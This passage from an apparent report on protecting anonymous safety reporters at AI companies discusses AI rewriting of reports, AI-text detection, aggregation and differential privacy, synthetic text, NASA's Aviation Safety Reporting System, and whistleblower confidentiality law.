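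There is much less evidence on incident reports themselves. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models 19 reports of incidents in cancer treatment and asked them to find causes and suggest actions. The study didn't test whether a model can reword such a report without changing its facts, and part of the scoring relied on embedding similarity.

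### Removing style and removing evidence

How much an edit harms a report's accuracy or credibility depends mostly on whether it removes a style cue or a content cue. The table shows some possible edits to the invented bio-misuse report.

| Original wording | Possible edit | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| "whilst" | "while" | Nothing |
| "To be clear -- and I do want to be clear --" | Delete | Nothing |
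| "Happy to be wrong on this" | "I may be wrong" | Nothing |
| "eleven of the refusals" | "some of the refusals" | A figure to check against the log |
| "the second checkpoint" | "an early version" | The means to repeat the test |
| "I also asked for filter-off numbers last year" | Delete | Evidence that managers had a warning |

"Happy to be wrong on this" is a personal turn of phrase, but it also shows the investigator how sure the reporter is. A model told to remove quirks might delete it, which would make the report sound more certain than the reporter is. The reporter can avoid this by replacing the phrase with a plain hedge.

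Content cues differ in how much they identify the writer and how much they help an investigator. The request for filter-off results identifies the writer, but an investigator can repeat the test without knowing about the request. Deleting it weakens any complaint that managers ignored a warning, but an investigator can still check the main claim. Deleting the reference to the checkpoint would probably damage the report more and might protect the writer less. A reporter has to judge each line this way, and a model that doesn't know the team can't do it well.

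### Recognising AI wording and human ideas

A reader may also notice that a machine wrote the report. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's words and who came up with its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. The table gives Claude Fable 5.2's results on a sample of 860 documents.

| Source of the text | Words judged to be AI's | Ideas judged to be AI's |
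|---|---|---|
| Human ideas and words | 0% | 0% |
| Human ideas, AI words | 81% | 1% |
| AI ideas and words | 97% | 89% |
| AI ideas, human words | 0% | 98% |

The 81% probably understates how often the model would recognise a fully reworded report, because the sample's AI-worded documents included some with only very light AI edits. GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well on wording and costs less than three cents per document.

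Detectors can probably recognise AI writing in short reports too. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the commercial detector Pangram on texts including product reviews of about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. Its accuracy largely held up on passages under 50 words and on text run through software designed to make AI writing look human. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on their type, so a hotline that used it would mistake many human-written reports for AI writing.

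### Whether readers believe a machine-worded report

Readers can recognise AI wording and still trust the content. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) describes an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece that a detector flagged as entirely AI-written. Its author, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, replied, "Of course I used AI", and the newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece as his genuine opinion. The writer of an anonymous report can't vouch for the text under their own name, as Druckenmiller could, so the reader has to judge the report on its content.

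These studies didn't test how hotline staff treat machine-worded reports. Staff would have some reason to be suspicious, because a model lets one person produce hundreds of plausible complaints with little effort. But rejecting reports because of their wording would be a poor response. Suppose a hotline receives 100 genuine reports that a model has reworded and 100 that a model has made up. At Fable 5.2's rates, rejecting every report with AI wording would leave only 19 genuine reports and three or four invented ones. Rejecting only reports with AI ideas would leave 99 genuine reports and 11 invented ones.

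Those rates come from essays, stories, reviews and other texts that are mostly much longer than a hotline report, so results on real reports would probably be worse. A test of ideas also can't detect lies. If someone with a grudge invents an accusation and has a model word it, the ideas still come from a person, so the hotline has to check the facts whatever the test shows.

Checkable facts also make a report look less like something a model made up. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a detector, IdeaLens, to assess a text's ideas from an outline of it. It flagged 95% of texts as AI when a person had given the writing model only a topic, but 7% when the model had worked from a full outline written by a person. The rate fell most when the outlines began to include actual content. A reporter who gives the model detailed notes is therefore less likely to arouse suspicion than one who asks it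 for "a complaint about unsafe testing".

IdeaLens tended to classify ideas as AI-generated when the details could apply to almost anything, or when figures lacked the context needed to check them. It tended to treat specific sources and stated limitations as signs of human ideas. Deleting dates, checkpoints and figures can therefore make a genuine report harder to investigate and harder to believe. However, IdeaLens is weaker on short texts, so its classification of a brief report deserves little weight.

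The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected identify hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose. So a reporter who deletes an honest "I think" to sound more human would make the report a little more credible but less accurate.

### Clearer reports and second-language writers

Rewriting can also make a report more useful. An angry or frightened person may bury the main event under background, and a model can put it first. Readers can value a tidier text even when it isn't complete. The physicians in the hospital trial rated 133 of 208 summaries positively despite the omissions, and one praised a "great summary of a complex patient".

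People who write in a second language may gain the most from rewriting. Grammatical errors can make a competent engineer seem careless, and non-native phrasing can help identify the writer, as it did when Fable 5.2 named one reviewer. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions could treat a model that rephrases a non-native speaker's draft differently from one that writes the whole text. A hotline that rejected all AI wording would harm these reporters most.

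People writing in English as a second language may find it harder to notice that a rewrite has changed "may have turned off" to "had turned off". They can write the important facts in their first language and check the English version against them. Some channels don't require English. The European Commission's whistleblower tool accepts reports in any EU language, although a report in Estonian would greatly narrow the list of possible authors.

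### Checks that protect the facts

A reporter can prevent many errors by listing the facts before using a model. The list for the refusal test would contain the date, version 4.2.1, the 11 answers out of 40, the fact that the writer ran the test, and the uncertainty about the filter. After the rewrite, the reporter looks for each item in the new text to find omissions, then checks every claim against the original to find inventions.

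A text search is better than a similarity score for checking dates, figures and version numbers. Searching the rewrite for "4.2.1" would have exposed the missing digit. Quotations from company documents should stay exactly as they are, since their wording isn't the reporter's style. Access to the document may still be a clue to who the reporter is.

A person needs to check whether a rewrite preserves the report's hedges. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting versions that change the certainty. A model can help find suspicious sentences, but it agrees with people only moderately, which isn't enough for it to approve a text alone. Baral likewise recommends using automatic scores to rank passages for human review, but not to certify them. The reporter should run any such check offline because it requires the original draft.

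The reporter should also approve the final text, since nobody else knows exactly what they saw. General satisfaction with it isn't enough. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote alone, even though they felt it was less in their own voice. Checking each claim takes longer but is more likely to catch a changed meaning. If the hotline does the rewriting, it can send the text to the reporter through a secure inbox for approval before investigators read it.

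Finally, the reporter can add a line saying that a model changed the wording and that they checked every fact. This reveals little, because a reader with a good detector may recognise the AI prose anyway, and it gives that reader an innocent explanation for the prose.

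## Aggregation, structured forms and intermediaries

A rewritten report is still a single text with all its facts, but the people who run a channel can keep that text away from anyone who might recognise the writer. They can release only totals or themes drawn from many reports (aggregation), replace free text with checkboxes, or have an outsider read the reports and pass on information about the hazards. Totals and checkboxes hide style almost completely, but they also hide rare events, which are often the main reason for having a channel.

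### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Many employers show survey results only for groups above a minimum size, often five or ten people. The rule resembles k-anonymity, which *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) describes as making each person indistinguishable from k − 1 others.

A minimum group size protects individual answers when one figure is published, but not when two figures cover overlapping groups. Suppose ten people rate the statement "I can raise safety concerns here" from 1 to 5, and their average is 3.2. A manager then filters out the newest member, and the other nine average 3.0. The ratings total 32 for all ten people and 27 for the nine, so the manager can work out that the newest member answered 5.

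tenth answer = (10 × 3.2) − (9 × 3.0) = 32 − 27 = 5

Both groups are above a minimum of five, yet the manager now knows one person's answer. That answer is a harmless 5, but the same calculation would expose a 1. Subtraction can also recover the result for a team too small to be listed, if the company publishes its overall average and the averages of all the other teams. If all ten people answer 1, the average reveals every answer without subtraction.

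A company can prevent most of this by fixing the groups in advance and never letting them overlap. It can also round averages to the nearest half point. Both averages above then become 3.0, and the tenth person could have given any answer from 1 to 5. Rounding protects less well if managers can request averages for many slightly different groups.

### Differential privacy for counts

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, give the standard definition:

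Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the procedure that produces the published result, X and X′ are datasets that differ in one person's entry, and S is any set of possible results. The small number δ allows for rare failures. If δ is zero, whether she ticked the box can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

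The publisher can protect a count by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The figures in the table apply to a manager who initially thinks an employee is as likely to have ticked the box as not.

| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest probability after publication | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.1 |

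At ε = 1, the error hardly matters if 60 of 200 staff tick the box. But if two people in a team of ten tick it, the published count will be off by two or more about one time in seven.

Ratings need more noise than counts, because one person who switches from 1 to 5 changes the total by 4. With ε = 1, the average for ten people would typically be off by 0.4, and the average for 200 by 0.02. A manager who tried the subtraction again would get the tenth person's answer with an average error of 6, which makes it useless on a five-point scale. But the protection weakens with each release. Five surveys at ε = 1 add up to ε = 5, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to 148.

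Differential privacy also hides a lone warning. If one employee reports that managers are withholding test results, the published counts must look much as they would have without that report. This protects the employee, but a board that reads only the counts could miss the hazard.

### Redacted and synthetic text

Text is harder to protect than numbers. Papadopoulou and colleagues cite legal research that found free text is almost impossible to anonymise completely without radically altering the content or deleting the original.

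Simple redaction can miss even the writer's name. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) examined 5.0 million police crash reports after the data's owner had replaced names and telephone numbers with placeholders. About 4.65% still contained what looked like a title and surname, and most of these named the officer reporting the crash.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested what an investigator could learn from text without names. One of their two collections consists of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions. The simulated investigator knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record. A program looked for the sanitised record that best matched those facts, and a language model then judged how much of the original record the match revealed. This attack relies on content, so disguising the writer's style would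 not stop it.

The researchers measured usefulness by having a language model answer each exam question with the sanitised description instead of the original. Some descriptions were synthetic, meaning that a model trained on the real records had written new ones.

| Version of the record | Information still recoverable | Right record found | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 92% | 69% |
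| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| Personal details removed by a model, then paraphrased | 67% | 70% | 67% |
| Three rounds of guessing and removing personal attributes | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| Synthetic | 48% | – | 61% |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 10% | – | 42% |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | – | 41% |
| No record at all | – | – | 44% |

The Azure tool removed names and dates but left symptoms, habits and test results.

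The 48% figure for synthetic text may be too high for other uses, because the model had the matching exam question and answer when it wrote each description. For the second collection, ChatGPT conversations, the model had no such guide, and only 17% of the information was recoverable. However, the mix of topics in the synthetic conversations differed noticeably from the original.

To apply differential privacy, the researchers limited how much each record could influence the model's training and added noise. This protected the patients but badly degraded the generated records. One description called a man healthy, with no abnormalities, and then listed tenderness throughout his back and limbs. The exam-taking model did worse with such descriptions than with none. GPT-2, the model that wrote them, dates from 2019, and newer models may lose less quality.

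The formal guarantee probably explains little of the improvement in privacy. At ε = 1,024, the formula allows a likelihood ratio 445 digits long, which is no protection. The text probably revealed less mainly because the noise had destroyed much of its content. Papadopoulou and colleagues conclude that such methods suit synthetic training data but not documents that must keep their meaning, and a safety report is such a document.

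### Several synthetic texts from one account

A reporter who answers follow-up questions leaves several texts under one pseudonym. Ma and colleagues designed a method for this problem in August 2026. By "aggregation" they mean an attacker pooling one account's texts, not a summary of many people's reports. Their method rewrites an account's posts as a set:

1. A model summarises each post.
2. A second model writes four new versions from the summary.
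3. A program discards the two versions closest in style to the original.
4. From the rest, it picks versions that make two batches of posts by the same account look different from each other and similar to other people's batches.

The researchers tested it on 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship. An attacking program took one batch of a user's posts and tried to find the same user's other batch. The table shows how often the right user was among the program's top eight guesses, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance.

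| Posts in each batch | Original posts | Synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 3–4% |
| 4 | 98% | 9–12% |
| 8 | 100% | 28–32% |
| 16 | 100% | 61–64% |

The method almost perfectly hides who wrote a single post, but it becomes less effective as an author's posts accumulate. Single posts scored only 53 to 55 out of 100 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning, so the method may also have removed much of their content.

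This attacker compared one synthetic batch with another, whereas an employer would usually compare synthetic text with an employee's real emails. A second test came closer to the employer's position by comparing synthetic tweets with real articles by the same journalists, or synthetic articles with their real tweets. Among 500 journalists, the program ranked the right one first at most 2.2% of the time.

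Ma and colleagues also offer a version with differential privacy, but they say the guarantee covers only the choice of summary, not the final text. A channel that advertises "differentially private" rewriting could likewise be describing only one of several steps. They also warn that if an account is made to resemble its neighbours, someone can mistake it for one of them, which is a particular danger in small groups.

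*Anonpsy* (2026) describes a more radical approach, which rebuilds psychiatric case histories from structured outlines. In one illustrative case, all five psychiatrists who compared the versions thought that a plain rewrite by a language model carried a higher risk of identifying the patient than the rebuilt version did. The rebuilt version kept the patient's symptom but changed its emotional setting. Invented context may be acceptable in a case history for teaching, but it would be false evidence in a safety report.

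### Checkbox forms and theme summaries

A form made up only of checkboxes contains none of the reporter's own wording, so there is no style to match. The content of the answers can still help identify the reporter. Five questions with four options each allow 1,024 combinations, more than enough to give each of 200 employees a different one. Questions about team, job and years of service are the riskiest because an employer can look up the answers in its own records.

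A form also works only for hazards that its designer thought of. The writer of the bio-misuse report would probably have to tick "evaluation problem" and "other". The form would omit the main finding, that the refusals came from a filter and not from the model. Adding a text box would solve this but expose the writer's style again. An analyst could instead read the free text and fill in the categories, so that managers see only the form.

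Theme summaries have a similar weakness, because they are least likely to include the most specialised hazards, which few people are able to notice. Suppose a company reports only the survey themes that at least five people mention. "Staff want clearer rules for stopping a launch" might qualify. But if only three people could have run the bio-misuse evaluation, their concern can't reach five mentions even if they all write about it.

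Lowering the minimum to one would bring these concerns back, but a theme with one author is a paraphrased report. Comparing versions of a summary can also expose someone. If a theme first appears in an update after one late response, managers who know who responded late can work out who raised it. The person or model that writes the summary also has to read the original comments.

Rare but serious hazards are better reported outside the survey process, to someone who can read the full text, question the writer and decide what to pass on.

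### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known intermediary of this kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can penalise pilots, tried collecting safety reports itself. It received none in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union insisted that the FAA must not receive the reports. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976.

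NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it handles a report:

1. The reporter describes the event and fills in an identification strip with a name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it concerns a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
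4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
5. Analysts remove other identifying details, categorise the event and combine reports about the same event into one record.
6. NASA destroys the original and puts the finished record in a public database.

The system therefore starts out confidential and ends up close to anonymous. The analysts know the reporter's name at first, but after the fourth step only the reporter should have a record of it. The strip also proves when a pilot filed, which matters because the FAA will normally impose no penalty on a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files within ten days.

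Reporters have to trust everyone who sees their names, and most of those people are not NASA civil servants. In 2018 the staff were 28 employees of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and some of those doing the first screening were young pilots from a nearby university, according to AOPA.

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). One alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could misread in bad weather. The analysts can issue an alert after a single report, without waiting for four more people to notice a new hazard.

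NASA and the FAA both say that the Aviation Safety Reporting System has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That is impressive after 50 years, but the claim is self-reported and covers only leaks from inside the system. If an airline manager recognised a pilot from a published record, NASA would probably never find out.

It is possible to recognise a reporter's writing because many published records keep the reporter's own account. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the database includes reporters' narratives with identifying details removed. Staff remove or generalise names, dates and times, and often replace the airport with "ZZZ", but the pilot's phrasing presumably remains. Only about 7% of reports were going online in 2018, which limits how many reporters are exposed.

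Aviation's de-identification would work less well for AI companies. "Airport ZZZ" could be any of hundreds of airports, but if a report could concern only five companies, hiding the name removes just 2.3 bits of information. The company would also recognise its own evaluation at once. Editing also can't replace the FAA's agreement not to use the reports against pilots, which leaves the agency little reason to look for the writers. A company may have a strong reason to look for them if a report accuses its managers.

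### Access limits and two-way messages

An in-house team can do some of what NASA does, but staff have less reason to trust it. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* warns that reporters to internal systems may hold back details, and that an organisation may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad. An outside firm is more independent, but not fully so if the company pays it and can replace it.

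Whoever receives the reports can limit who reads them. The most useful rule is probably to keep each report separate from writing it could be compared with, so that nobody who sees the original text can also search staff email. Technical experts rarely need the original. For the bio-misuse report, an intermediary could ask an engineer to repeat the test with the output filter off, without showing the engineer the complaint. The request would still reveal that someone had raised the issue, and colleagues might guess who.

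How well access limits work depends on what readers do with a report. A log can record who opened it, but not whether that person photographed the screen or retyped a paragraph into a chatbot at home.

Two-way anonymous messaging lets the first report be vaguer, because investigators can ask for the checkpoint or the date once they know they need it. But each reply adds to the writing that someone could match to the reporter.

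An intermediary can reduce this risk by keeping the original replies to itself and passing on only the facts. It can also ask questions that need only a short answer, such as "Was the filter on (yes, no or unknown)?" It should also check whether the answers could help identify the reporter, since even a routine-sounding question like "Were you at the launch review?" could cut 200 suspects to 12.

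### Legal duties not to identify reporters

Article 16 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive bars disclosure of a reporter's identity beyond the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court proceedings. The ban also covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the identity, which seems to include a distinctive writing style. Article 23 requires member states to penalise people and organisations that breach this confidentiality rule, retaliate or try to hinder reporting. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each country sets its own.

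Neither article mentions trying to work out who wrote an anonymous report. A manager who runs a style comparison and tells nobody may not have disclosed anything. If the manager then punishes the writer, the ban on retaliation applies, and the directive also protects anonymous reporters who are later identified. It requires the employer to prove that the punishment had another cause, but the employee must first show that they made the report, which ends their anonymity.

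The American rules examined here mostly bind government agencies. The FAA promises in its circular that it won't seek the identities of people who report to NASA, and a federal regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The circular doesn't have the force of law, and neither the circular nor the regulation stops an airline from trying to identify a pilot. The law on whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission likewise restricts what the Commission may reveal about them, with exceptions for some legal proceedings.

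*FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order under which the FAA will generally withhold safety information that members of an industry partnership share voluntarily, even if someone files a freedom of information request. The order does not protect reports of suspected crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish de-identified or aggregated information. The order keeps members of the public, including journalists and competitors, from reading the protected reports, but it does not stop people who already have the reports from reading them.

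All these duties are hard to enforce when someone with legitimate access to a report can ask a language model about it without leaving a trail like the one at Barclays. NASA's practice of destroying the originals helps, because nobody can test a deleted report on a stronger model later. But a company investigating a serious hazard may need, or be legally required, to keep its evidence. It could keep the test results and a list of the facts, and delete the reporter's own words once the reporter has confirmed that the list is right.
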